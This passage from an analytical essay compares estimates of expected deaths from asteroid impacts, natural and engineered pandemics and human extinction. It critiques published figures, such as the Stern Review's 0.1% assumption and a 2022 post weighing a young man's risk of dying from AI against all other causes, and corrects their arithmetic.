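| Tobacco | 5,000,000 | Deaths assigned to a cause by inference |

According to the note, the entries differ in type, and the number of asteroid deaths would be zero in most years and enormous in a very few. Malaria kills about as many people every year as the table indicates, but no asteroid is verified to have killed anyone.

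The table also mixes causes of death, such as malaria, with risk factors, such as tobacco and air pollution (2 million deaths a year). As with the GBD's two lists, adding the rows could count some deaths twice.

An earlier draft also had a row for climate change, with the World Health Organization's estimate of 150,000 deaths a year. The steering committee removed the row. Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who sat on one of the report's panels, wrote a dissent.

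By his account, the committee's two reasons were that a debate about climate change might distract from the report and that the numbers were irrelevant to asteroids. The published note says the committee did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons". Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the committee, told Scientific American he had worried about mixing actual statistics with figures based on assumptions, some shakier than others. Michael A'Hearn, a panel member, said there were doubts about the predicted number of climate deaths and confirmed that fear of distraction was one reason. He would have listed only separate events with identifiable victims, which might have removed air pollution and tobacco too.

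Boslough replied that controversy is no reason to drop data, and that climate change was more relevant than anything else in the table. About half of the asteroid deaths come from impacts above the threshold, where most victims would die of starvation, exposure or violence after the climate changed and farming collapsed, rather than from the impact itself. He accepted that the climate figure was uncertain, but thought every number in the table was, perhaps especially the one for impacts.

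Boslough was right about consistency. The WHO figure estimated deaths that were already happening in 2000 from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoea and flooding. It required judgement about what had caused those deaths, but so did the tobacco figure. The asteroid figure required a guess about how many people would starve after an event that nobody has ever seen. A'Hearn's rule would at least have been consistent, but it would have excluded asteroids from a table meant to put them in context.

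Some of the climate row's 150,000 deaths were from malaria, so the table would presumably have counted them twice. Separate lists for causes of death and risk factors would have avoided this, with the asteroid figure marked as a forecast in whichever list it appeared.

Boslough's own comparison of the two threats is less convincing. He put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at more than 20% for climate change and 0.0005% for asteroids, a ratio of 40,000. For the first figure, he assumed that 4°C of warming is enough for a catastrophe. With a threshold of 8°C, the chance was 2%. In the asteroid model, a catastrophe means that at least 10% of humanity dies, but he gave no death toll for either amount of warming. The two catastrophes may therefore differ greatly in size, so the ratio of their chances is of little use for comparing expected deaths.

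### The comparison with lightning

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) deliberately left expected deaths out of their newer comparison, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, because they thought averaging hides the difference between common impacts that do local damage and rare ones that affect everybody. Instead, they compared the chance that an asteroid larger than 140 m hits anywhere on Earth with the chance that one particular person is, for example, in a car crash or struck by lightning.

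Nugent and colleagues simulated the orbits of 5 million near-Earth objects over 150 years, and three hit the Earth. That gives each object an impact probability of 4 × 10^-9 per year. Multiplying by an estimated 22,800 objects of this size gives a probability of about 9 × 10^-5 per year that one hits the Earth, or 0.65% over a lifetime of 71 years. Three impacts are very few to base a rate on. Nugent and colleagues also calculated the probability for two and four impacts, which gave 6 × 10^-5 and 1.2 × 10^-4 per year, but a 95% confidence interval would be wider, from about 2 × 10^-5 to 2.7 × 10^-4. Two other recent studies found 4 × 10^-5.

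They also kept the asteroids that astronomers have already found and cleared, though they acknowledged that one could argue for removing them. For someone asking about the risk in their own lifetime, these asteroids should be removed, as they were in 2010. Removing them would roughly halve the 0.65%.

Their headline result was that an impact is more likely than an individual being struck by lightning. On their figures it is about 100 times more likely, since an American has a lifetime chance of roughly 1 in 16,000 of being struck. But this compares an impact anywhere on the planet with a lightning strike on one particular person. Lightning strikes somebody in the United States about 277 times a year. Most impacts of this size would kill only a tiny fraction of humanity, or nobody, so the result doesn't mean that a person is more likely to die from an asteroid than from lightning. Lightning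 kills about 28 of 320 million Americans a year, or 1 in 12 million. The 91 expected deaths a year from asteroids, shared among 6.8 billion people, come to 1 in 75 million, so an American is about six times more likely to die from lightning.

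## Pandemics: expected deaths from insurance models and from forecasts

Nobody can list the viruses that might cause the next pandemic the way astronomers can list and track known asteroids, so estimates of expected deaths rely on past pandemics, simulations or the judgement of forecasters. The historical record is short, and the influenza of 1918–20 killed many times more people than any flu pandemic since. Published estimates disagree mostly about how often to expect a pandemic at least that deadly.

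### The exceedance curve

Insurers model pandemics with a continuous exceedance curve, rather than the few size classes used for asteroids. The curve shows the annual probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. The return time is one divided by this probability, so a pandemic with an annual probability of 1% has a return time of 100 years, like a 100-year flood.

Expected deaths are the area under the curve. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills 5 million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 30 million. The chance of at least 5 million deaths is then 3%, and the chance of anything between that and 30 million is 1%. The curve is two steps, with an area of

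3% × 5 million + 1% × 25 million = 400,000 expected deaths per year

Multiplying each death toll by its own probability gives the same answer (100,000 + 300,000).

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, fitted a curve of this kind to influenza. For moderate pandemics they used history. Six flu pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. For severe ones they relied on modelling for the insurance industry, which put the annual risk of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5% and 1%. They arrived at 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones. In 2015 the world had about 7.35 billion people, so

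(0.93 + 0.05) ÷ 10,000 × 7.35 billion = 720,000 expected deaths per year

Severe pandemics account for 95% of this, even though moderate ones are more common. The reason is the shape of the curve. Fan and colleagues found that an exponential curve, on which the probability of very large tolls soon becomes tiny, fitted worse than this one:

r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−[1 + 1/(1 − f)]

Here r(s) is the annual probability of a pandemic that kills at least s people per 10,000, m is one divided by the expected toll, and f sets how slowly the curve falls. They estimated f at −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. For large tolls, doubling the toll cuts the probability by about 60%. Pandemics twice as large therefore contribute about 80% as much to expected deaths (0.4 × 2). The contribution shrinks so slowly that pandemics far worse than any on record still matter to the total.

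The formula also has no upper limit on deaths. With an expected toll of 0.98 per 10,000, it puts the annual probability of a pandemic that kills everyone at about one in a million, and about 3% of the area under the curve lies beyond that point, where deaths would exceed the world's population. The data behind the curve stop at pandemics that killed a few per cent of humanity at most, so an extinction probability read off it would come almost entirely from the choice of formula, not from evidence about extinction.

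Fan and colleagues thought their inputs were probably conservative. They assumed that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed at least 20 million people, or 1.1% of the world's population. India alone, with 18% of the world's population, lost 14 million people, and it is hard to believe that only about 6 million died everywhere else.

### 100,000 versions of next year

*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) simulates outbreaks instead of fitting a formula to past ones. Each outbreak starts with one infected person somewhere in the world. The model randomly draws how contagious the disease is, how often it kills, and how soon vaccines and other controls arrive. It then tracks the infection day by day as it spreads through commuting and air travel, until transmission stops.

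The result is a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, which are 100,000 versions of next year and not a forecast of the distant future. Sorting these years by deaths gives the exceedance curve directly. The 1,000th worst year out of 100,000 had 68 million deaths, so the annual probability of at least 68 million is 1%. These are some points on the curve for flu and coronaviruses:

| Deaths worldwide | Annual probability of at least this many |
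|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 4.2% |
| 22 million | 2.9% |
| 35 million | 2% |
| 68 million | 1% |
| 110 million | 0.5% |
| 220 million | 0.1% |

The area can be checked by hand by adding up strips. Between 35 and 68 million deaths, the probability falls from 2% to 1%. That strip is 33 million wide and averages 1.5% high, so it adds about 500,000 expected deaths per year. The strips up to 220 million add up to about 2.4 million, and larger pandemics bring the total to the 2.5 million that Madhav and colleagues report. That total is a long-run average, whereas ordinary lower respiratory infections kill about as many people every year. Ebola and similar fevers, which the researchers simulated separately, add only 26,000 expected deaths per year.

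Again, a few huge events cause most of the deaths. About half of the simulated outbreaks kill an average of 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths. The later book version of *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* gives an average toll of 330 million for the largest class, pandemics that kill more than 200 million. That is about 4% of humanity, so extinction contributes essentially nothing to the 2.5 million. Anyone who thinks a pandemic could kill everyone has to add the expected deaths from extinction separately.

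The total is about three and a half times the 720,000 of Fan and colleagues. Population growth explains little of the difference, as the rates per 10,000 people show:

| Expected deaths per 10,000 people per year | Fan and colleagues | Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| Coronaviruses | Not included | 1.1 |

About half of the increase comes from adding coronaviruses, and the rest from a higher estimate for flu. Fan and colleagues reported that their model roughly matched an earlier estimate of 21 to 33 million deaths for a pandemic with a return time of 100 to 200 years. In the newer catalogue, a 100-year event kills 68 million people and a 200-year event kills 110 million.

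Madhav and colleagues corrected for unreported deaths, which raises the estimate. They also argued that a short historical record tends to understate the average. When a few enormous events make up most of the total, a small sample will usually contain too few of them. Simulation can add the missing events, but their size then depends on the model. Madhav and colleagues acknowledged that in a massive pandemic society might collapse, or governments might respond far more forcefully than the simulations assumed. They gave no confidence interval for the 2.5 million, because the only one they could calculate reflected the random sampling of simulated years and would have been misleadingly narrow.

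They nevertheless call the figure a lower bound because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, unknown pathogens and deaths after a pandemic disease becomes endemic.

Madhav and colleagues' best-known result is that a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has an annual probability of 2–3%, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. Over 25 years, the chance is 40–53%. Unlike the 2.5 million, this result is based on reported deaths. It compares the 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022 with the deaths that would be reported in the simulations. They put the true number of direct COVID-19 deaths at about 11 to 12 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. On the curve of true deaths, a toll that size has an annual probability of about 4%.

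The simulations also give the ages of the dead, so it is possible to estimate YLL:

| Age | Expected deaths per year | Years left per person | YLL per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 66,000 | 86 | 6 million |
| 1–9 | 200,000 | 81 | 16 million |
| 10–19 | 110,000 | 71 | 8 million |
| 20–39 | 710,000 | 56 | 40 million |
| 40–59 | 530,000 | 37 | 20 million |
| 60–79 | 620,000 | 19 | 12 million |
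| 80 and over | 220,000 | 8 | 2 million |

For each age group, the remaining years of life come from the GBD's 2010 reference life table, using an age near the middle of the group. The total is a little over 100 million YLL per year, or about 42 years per death. People over 60 account for a third of the deaths but only about an eighth of the YLL. Some of them would have died soon anyway, which is why death rates have dipped after past pandemics, but the GBD would still count the full number of years from its table.

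### Average frequency with worst-case severity

The 2016 blog post *Potential Additions to the Global Burden of Disease Study* reached a similar figure, 92 million DALYs per year, assuming a 3% annual probability of a pandemic that kills 62 million people, with 49.58 years lost per death. Its author added this estimate to a chart of the GBD's 2013 results, where pandemics ranked just above neglected tropical diseases and malaria (91 million DALYs) and below unintentional injuries (106 million).

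The agreement with the simulations is a coincidence, since the post gave all three twentieth-century pandemics the severity of 1918. To correct this, each pandemic needs its own death toll. Madhav and colleagues scaled past tolls to the population of 2020, which gives 1.9 to 4 million deaths for the pandemic of 1957 and 2.2 million for that of 1968. Taking 2.9 million for 1957 and keeping the post's 62 million for 1918, each with a probability of 1% a year:

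1% × 62 million + 1% × 2.9 million + 1% × 2.2 million = 671,000 expected deaths per year

At 49.58 years of life lost (YLL) per death, that is 33 million YLL, a little over a third of the original figure. On the 2013 chart, pandemics would drop below seven other causes, to just under cirrhosis.

The choice of severity matters this much because the three pandemics were so unequal:

| Severity assigned to every pandemic | Deaths per pandemic | Expected deaths per year | YLL per year |
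|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the three (1957) | 2.9 million | 87,000 | 4 million |
| Average of the three | 22.4 million | 671,000 | 33 million |
| Worst of the three (1918) | 62 million | 1.86 million | 92 million |

Only the average gives the right expected value. A typical pandemic is far milder than the average, so treating every pandemic as typical would underestimate expected deaths, and this error would be larger than the blog post's overestimate.

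The post's method also responds badly to new data. Including the 2009 flu pandemic would bring the count to four pandemics in 116 years. This would raise the frequency to 3.4% a year and the estimated burden by 14 million DALYs a year, to 106 million, even though the 2009 pandemic killed fewer than 600,000 people.

The corrected estimate of 671,000 expected deaths a year is close to the 720,000 of Fan and colleagues, but it depends almost entirely on the 1918 pandemic. Historians' estimates of that pandemic's death toll run from 20 to 100 million, or 87 to 433 million when scaled to 2020. Using the scaled range instead of 62 million gives 0.9 to 4.4 million expected deaths a year. The frequency is at least as uncertain, since one such pandemic in a century is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from one every 18 years to one every 4,000 years.

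### From forecasts for 2100 to an annual death rate

History is even less help with engineered viruses, since none has caused a pandemic on the scale considered here. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) therefore uses forecasts. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether the health and income gains from faster scientific progress would outweigh the harm from helping people build such viruses, so he needed to express that harm as a death rate.

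The forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It had about 170 participants, half of them "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and half of them subject experts. They made forecasts alone, debated them in groups, and then revised them. For pandemics, Clancy used the median answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. For engineered pathogens, these were:

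| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| More than 10% die within five years | 0.85% | 4% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.01% | 1% |

Clancy first adjusted the forecasts for the possibility that the world changes beyond recognition before 2100, through extinction from another cause or an economic transformation by AI. He assumed that there would be no engineered pandemics after such a change. A forecaster who expects such a change may therefore give a low probability of an engineered pandemic by 2100 while thinking the risk in any ordinary year is high. Dividing the forecasts by the probability that the world stays recognisable raised the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16% and the experts' from 10.25% to 14.62%. The adjusted figures are the right basis for estimating the risk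 in a given year if the world is still much the same, but the original forecasts are the right basis for average expected deaths over the whole century.

Clancy then spread the risk over the years. The tournament's participants had also made forecasts for 2030 and 2050, and those for 2030 imply an annual probability of 0.04% (superforecasters) or 0.18% (experts) that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people. Clancy assumed that this probability jumps once, when the technology becomes good enough, and stays at the higher level. He placed the jump in 2038 for superforecasters and 2037 for experts, and calculated the new level from the forecasts for 2050.

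No forecaster chose those dates. A later jump would squeeze the same risk into fewer years before 2050 and so make each of them more dangerous, but any date from 2030 to about 2040 gives a level within 25% of his. His new levels were 0.08% and 0.58%. (His text also gives 0.53% for the experts, which is what his formula produces for 2037. Using it would lower their final death rate by about 3%.)

If the experts' higher level lasted until 2100, the chance of at least one such pandemic by then would be about 32%, more than double their adjusted forecast. This exaggerates the risk only for pandemics that kill 1–10% of people, because Clancy matched the risk of deadlier ones to the forecasts for 2100.

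Finally, he needed a death toll for each kind of pandemic. The tournament's questions gave thresholds, and "more than 10%" covers everything from 800 million deaths to nearly 8 billion. Clancy assumed that pandemics between 1% and 10% kill 2% of people on average, and that those between 10% and 100% kill 20%. With a population of 8 billion, his annual probabilities after the jump give:

| Share of people killed | Assumed average | Annual probability, superforecasters | Expected deaths per year | Annual probability, experts | Expected deaths per year |
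|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 2% | 0.067% | 107,000 | 0.49% | 784,000 |
| 10–100% | 20% | 0.0128% | 205,000 | 0.0669% | 1.07 million |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.00016% | 13,000 | 0.0228% | 1.82 million |
| Total | | | 325,000 | | 3.68 million |

Before the jump, the totals are about 160,000 and 600,000. Neither includes any deaths from extinction, because Clancy assumed that nobody can yet engineer a virus that would kill everyone. These lower figures are the ones to compare with deaths from other causes today.

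Extinction makes up half of the experts' total after the jump, but only 4% of the superforecasters'. Clancy calculated that the increase in the experts' death rate is equivalent to an extra year like 2021, when COVID-19 caused about 10 million excess deaths, every two and a half years. But the experts did not forecast pandemics that often; much of their figure comes from a single event that would probably never happen.

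### Between 10% and 100%

The 20% is Clancy's own choice, and nothing in the tournament's answers fixes it. Replacing it with other averages, and leaving everything else alone, changes the totals after the jump as follows:

| Average share killed in the 10–100% range | Expected deaths per year, superforecasters | Expected deaths per year, experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (every such pandemic barely reaches the threshold) | 220,000 | 3.1 million |
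| 20% (Clancy) | 325,000 | 3.7 million |
| 55% (every share is equally likely) | 680,000 | 5.6 million |
| 100% (every such pandemic kills everyone) | 1.1 million | 8.0 million |

Treating a forecast of global catastrophe as a forecast of extinction, as in the last row, more than triples the result for the superforecasters.

An exceedance curve can narrow the choice of average toll. The forecasts provide two points on the curve, the probability that more than 10% of people die and the probability that everyone does. For superforecasters, the probability falls about 80-fold between these points, so most pandemics in this range must be near the 10% end. For experts, it falls only about fourfold. If each doubling of the toll reduces the probability by the same proportion, the average share killed is about 19% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. Clancy's 20% is therefore reasonable for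 superforecasters and somewhat low for experts. For the range from 1% to 10%, where he used 2%, the same method gives nearly 3%. Both changes together raise the totals to about 360,000 for superforecasters and 4.5 million for experts, a small correction compared with the tenfold gap between the two groups.

The extinction forecasts are less stable than that. Superforecasters first put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.1%, then at 0.01% in a survey after the tournament. The earlier answer would have added about 130,000 expected deaths a year instead of 13,000. Medians also hide disagreement within each group. At least two of the experts put the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 above 25%, and the median would be the same if they had said 90%. A mean would give their views more weight, but with only 14 experts, one or two people could heavily influence it.

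Clancy's calculation also counts no deaths from pandemics that kill less than 1% of humanity, such as COVID-19. In the simulations of natural pandemics, about a third of expected deaths come from pandemics that kill fewer than 50 million people, well under 1% of humanity.

### How often a natural pandemic kills 1% of humanity

Clancy's figures cover engineered pathogens, which Madhav and colleagues left out, so the two estimates could in principle be added. But the tournament also asked about natural pathogens, and its forecasters gave much lower probabilities than the simulations imply. In the simulated catalogue, a pandemic that kills more than 80 million people, about 1% of humanity, has an annual probability of 0.8%. If that probability stays constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic between 2023 and 2100 is 46%. The superforecasters put it at 3.62% and the experts at 8.14%.

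The annual risk in the simulations is about 17 times the superforecasters' estimate and 7 times the experts'. Applying Clancy's averages of 2% and 20% to the forecasts for natural pathogens gives roughly 260,000 expected deaths a year for superforecasters and 460,000 for experts, compared with 2.5 million in the simulations. Adding smaller pandemics to the forecasters' figures would close some, but not most, of this gap.

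Of the flu pandemics since 1700 that Fan and colleagues reviewed, only the one in 1918 killed more than 1% of humanity. This suggests an annual probability of about 0.3%, which is between the simulated and forecast figures. The forecasts look too low unless the forecasters had good reason to expect much better protection than the simulations assume. The simulations already account for better medicine by including vaccines and other controls, and they also include air travel, which would have spread the 1918 virus much faster. The simulated 0.8% is more than double the historical rate, but one such pandemic in three centuries is too little data to rule it out.

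## One person's risk: extinction compared with car crashes and natural death

Dividing expected deaths by the population gives the average person's risk of dying. For extinction, this risk equals the annual probability of extinction, because everyone would die. It can therefore be compared directly with a person's risk of dying in more ordinary ways. A widely reported 2016 comparison used car crashes, and a 2022 forum post used all other causes of death combined.

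### Where the 0.1% came from

The first comparison appeared in a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a nonprofit. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, wrote that extinction was over five times likelier than a car crash to kill a typical person. They took an annual probability of 0.1% from the Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of climate change for the British government. Under a constant hazard, that becomes

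1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% per century

The arithmetic is correct, but Stern assumed the 0.1% annual chance of extinction rather than estimating it. He used it to weight the welfare of people who will live later. He thought it wrong to value their welfare less merely because it lies in the future, so the only reason he accepted for giving it less weight was that they might never exist. At 0.1% a year, the welfare of people living 100 years from now counts for 90.5% as much as ours, compared with 37% if the chance were 1% a year.

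A higher rate would have made future climate damage count for less, and so weakened Stern's case for cutting emissions. Erring on the high side was therefore cautious for that purpose, but it could overstate how likely people are to die. A constant 0.1% annual risk would give humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Given Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of one in 14,000 a year for natural causes, people would have to be causing at least 93% of that 0.1% risk.

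The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016) described in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* how the assumption came to be presented as a finding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote in their main text that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance. A full-page pull quote repeated this and then called the figure an "estimate". The Atlantic based an article on the pull quote on 29 April 2016, and a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had assumed the figure.

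Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conceded the point in an errata notice that linked to the critique. They also got The Atlantic to change its online text and add a note that it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate. The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", ten times too high. Cook (2016) writes in *The end is nigh!* that they backed down within days of the report. But a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, still describes the 0.1% as the Stern Review's estimate.

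Sandman thought the mistake did little damage to the report's main point, that unlikely catastrophes deserve precautions just as car crashes do. That is fair for precautions, but the comparison of extinction with car crashes has no support other than the 0.1% figure.

### Giving both risks the same number of years

Even if 0.1% had been a real estimate, the comparison would have covered different periods, with 100 years for extinction and only 80 for a car crash. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), published in Fortune, compared the 9.5% with an American's lifetime chance of dying in a crash, which is 1 in 120. (The article converted this to 1.2%, but it is 0.83%.) The lifetime figure comes from an annual chance of 1 in 9,395 and a life of 80 years, as an article from the IEET, a technology think tank, explains.

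| Years allowed | Extinction at 0.1% a year | Car crash at 1 in 9,395 a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for extinction, 80 for crashes | 9.5% | 0.83% | 11.4 |
| 100 for both | 9.5% | 1.06% | 9.0 |
| 80 for both | 7.7% | 0.85% | 9.1 |
| 43 for both | 4.2% | 0.46% | 9.2 |
| 1 for both | 0.1% | 0.0106% | 9.4 |

Using different time periods for the two risks inflated the ratio by about a quarter. When both risks cover the same period, its length hardly changes the ratio, because both probabilities grow at nearly the same rate. It is therefore simplest to compare the two annual figures.

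All of these ratios are well above five. The claim of "more than five times" may rest on deaths worldwide. The committee that listed asteroids and malaria in the same table counted 1.2 million traffic deaths a year among 6.8 billion people, or 1 in 5,700, and a 0.1% annual risk is 5.7 times that. This ratio would fit a claim about the average person worldwide, but The Atlantic's original text, preserved in Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, applied "five times" to the average American, who is less likely to die on the road.

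### Salil Mehta's objections

Salil Mehta, who had led risk analysis at two US government bodies, attacked the calculation itself in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article*. Mehta's five objections vary widely in quality.

He began with the window. The average American alive at the time had about 43 years left and the average Indian 37, so neither would be exposed to a century of extinction risk. This is a good objection to the 9.5%. To die in an extinction, a person has to be alive when it happens, and other causes of death will usually get there first. The chance of dying this way in any future year is

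chance of still being alive that year × annual probability of extinction

Adding up the chances of being alive in each future year gives the person's remaining life expectancy. So, for small risks,

lifetime risk ≈ annual probability × remaining life expectancy

At 0.1% a year, this comes to a little over 4% for the average American and a little under 4% for the average Indian, less than half of the 9.5%. A newborn American, with a life expectancy of 79, would face a risk of about 7.6%. But the ratio between this risk and the risk of dying in a car crash stays at about nine, because people who die of heart disease at 60 cannot die in a crash at 75 either.

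Mehta also objected that the rates differ from person to person. Crash deaths are more common among the young, whereas extinction would kill people of every age. He was right, so the ratio of nine is only an average. It is lower for a young driver and higher for someone who seldom travels by road.

His argument about how extinction risk is spread over time is much weaker. He reasoned that catastrophes on this scale come centuries apart, so the risk over the next hundred years must start low and "ramp up". He therefore cut the 0.1% to a third, then reduced the result by a third because lives are shorter than a century. That left 0.02% a year, which he said equaled the risk of a car crash.

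A low average frequency does not make the early years safer. A die rolled once a year will show a six every six years on average, but the chance of a six is one in six every year, including the first. The chance that a six has come up *by* a given year starts low and climbs. Mehta compared his ramp to a Poisson distribution, but the standard Poisson model has a constant rate and so no ramp. Extinction risk may well rise over time, but that would need a cause, such as the arrival of a dangerous technology. The forecasts of engineered pandemics assumed such a cause.

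The deduction for short lives is also wrong for an annual rate, because someone with 43 years left faces the same risk this year as someone with 80. It belongs in a total for the century. Even if both deductions were right, 0.02% a year would still be about twice the American death rate from car crashes, 0.0106%.

Mehta's third complaint was that adding a catastrophe to a list of causes of death reduces deaths from the others. This is true, but the effect is tiny and works against his argument. Over 80 years, a 0.1% annual risk of extinction would lower an American's chance of dying in a crash from 0.85% to 0.82%, because a few people who would have died in crashes would die in the extinction first. The ratio of extinction risk to crash risk would therefore rise slightly, from 9.1 to 9.4.

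He also criticised rounding to a single digit, which causes the largest relative errors when that digit is a 1. Annual risks from 0.095% to 0.15% all round to 0.1%, but the corresponding risks per century range from 9.1% to 13.9%. This would matter for a measured quantity, but Stern's 0.1% was a round number from the start, with no more exact figure behind it. Rounding the crash rate to 0.01% raises the ratio only from 9.4 to 10.

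Finally, Mehta thought the report relied on far-fetched scenarios, such as 6°C of warming, but the 0.1% figure did not come from any climate scenario.

### Catastrophes that kill some people and spare others

Mehta's historical evidence is more useful than his adjustments. He counted two events in the past 2,000 years that killed at least 15% of the world's population, the last of them about 700 years ago. That is a rate of 0.1% a year, the same as Stern's. Sandman also counted two events, both pandemics, using the report's threshold of 10%.

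These were not extinctions, and most people lived through them. A person's risk is the annual probability multiplied by the share of people killed:

0.1% × 15% = 0.015% a year

That is about 1.4 times the American car-crash rate, and if a catastrophe killed 10% of people, the two risks would be almost equal. Dying in a global catastrophe may therefore be about as likely as dying in a car crash. This estimate doesn't rely on Stern, but the evidence for it is thin. Two events in 2,000 years are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.36%, and medieval death rates from plague may be a poor guide to modern ones.

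A similar confusion appears in the publisher's description of a 2021 book by Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist. The description gives a typical American a 1 in 6 chance of dying in a catastrophe, fifteen times the chance of dying in a car crash. The 1 in 6 appears to be Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe this century, which is broader than extinction. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, and assuming a constant hazard, an American with 43 years left would have a 7.5% chance of dying in one, not 17%. Leigh still used 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), where he defined extinction as the complete loss of the species.

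### A 23-year-old's chance of dying from AI

The second comparison comes from *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022), written under a pseudonym by a 23-year-old man in the UK. He estimated his chances of dying within 30 years from AI and from all other causes, to show that AI risk matters to people alive now, whatever one thinks about future generations.

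For AI he combined two forecasts that were influential at the time:

- The researcher Ajeya Cotra had given a probability for each year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, might arrive. The post's result implies a total of about 47% by 2052.
- The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report implied a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI was built.

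Multiplying the two gives 3.7%. For everything else he used British actuarial tables, which gave a man of his age a 5.3% chance of dying by 2052. He called these deaths "natural causes", but the tables cover all deaths, including those from crashes and suicide. AI's share is then

3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

No single ordinary cause accounted for more than a quarter of the 5.3%, or about 1.3 percentage points. With these inputs, AI was nearly three times as likely as any other single cause to kill him by 2052, as the title claims.

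The inputs were beliefs from 2022 that not everyone shared even then. Carlsmith had already more than doubled his overall estimate since first circulating the report. The post's author privately favoured a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI, and thought AGI more likely than not by 2040. He warned that nearly everyone who had studied these questions in detail was already inclined to take AI risk seriously.

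Commenters raised several other problems. Carlsmith's catastrophes include humanity permanently losing control to AI, which need not kill everyone. The calculation also left out every other kind of global catastrophe. One commenter put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.39% a year, and the chance that a given British person would die in it at 50%. Together these give that person a 5.7% chance of dying in such an exchange over 30 years, which is higher than either figure in the post. The author added a caveat in response. The table changes one input at a time.

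| Assumption | AI | Other causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As posted | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Half of AI catastrophes kill everyone, the rest nobody | 1.85% | 5.3% | 26% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI | 11.7% | 5.3% | 69% |
| Nuclear war included | 3.7% | 11% | 25% |
| Medical progress halves other deaths | 3.7% | 2.65% | 58% |
| AI risk ten times lower | 0.37% | 5.3% | 7% |

One commenter objected to comparing the two figures, because the actuarial figure comes from counting real deaths and the AI figure does not. The author replied that the actuarial figure is also a forecast, since it assumes that today's death rates will last for 30 years. He was right that the two can be compared. But the AI figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while the actuarial figure almost certainly isn't, so nearly all the uncertainty in the 41% comes from the AI figure.

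### The same sum for a person of 70

The post adds two probabilities as if nobody could be a victim of both causes. Few 23-year-old men will die of something else before an AI catastrophe arrives, so correcting for this overlap lowers the 3.7% by only about 0.1 percentage points.

At 70 the method breaks down. About 99% of British men of that age will die within 30 years anyway, and adding 3.7% gives a total of more than 100%. The sum has to allow for competing causes. Suppose the 3.7% is spread evenly over the 30 years, which makes about 0.12% a year. A British man of 70 has roughly 14 years left on average, so his chance of living to be killed by AI is

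0.12% × 14 = 1.7%

| Over the next 30 years | Man of 23 | Man of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies in an AI catastrophe | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Dies of something else | 5.2% | 97% |
| AI's share of his risk of death | 41% | 2% |

The older man's risk from AI is only about half as high. His share is much smaller mainly because his risk of dying from everything else is almost nineteen times as high. If AGI is more likely to come late in the 30 years than early, his share falls further, since fewer of today's 70-year-olds would be alive by then.

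The choice of 30 years matters as much as age. Everyone dies eventually, so over a whole lifetime, other causes account for every death that AI doesn't. Even if AGI were certain to arrive while the younger man was alive, his lifetime chance of dying from it could not exceed Carlsmith's 7.9%, as the author acknowledged. The 41% is instead the chance that AI would be the cause if he died before the age of 53.

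## Life-years lost if everyone died: population, age and life expectancy

Age affects both a person's chance of dying in an extinction and the number of years they would lose. A man of 23 has several times as many years to lose as a man of 70. Converting expected deaths into DALYs therefore requires the age distribution of the world's population and the remaining life expectancy at each age.

### Lewis's 247 billion life-years

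Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a simple estimate of this loss. He wanted to know how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view, which counts harm to people who exist but gives little or no weight to happy people who are never born. He took a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years:

7.6 billion × (70.5 − 38) = 247 billion life-years

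He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction this century, spread evenly, which makes 0.01% a year. That gives 760,000 expected deaths and 24.7 million expected life-years lost per year. (He went on to a cost per life-year, which needs a further assumption about what money achieves.)

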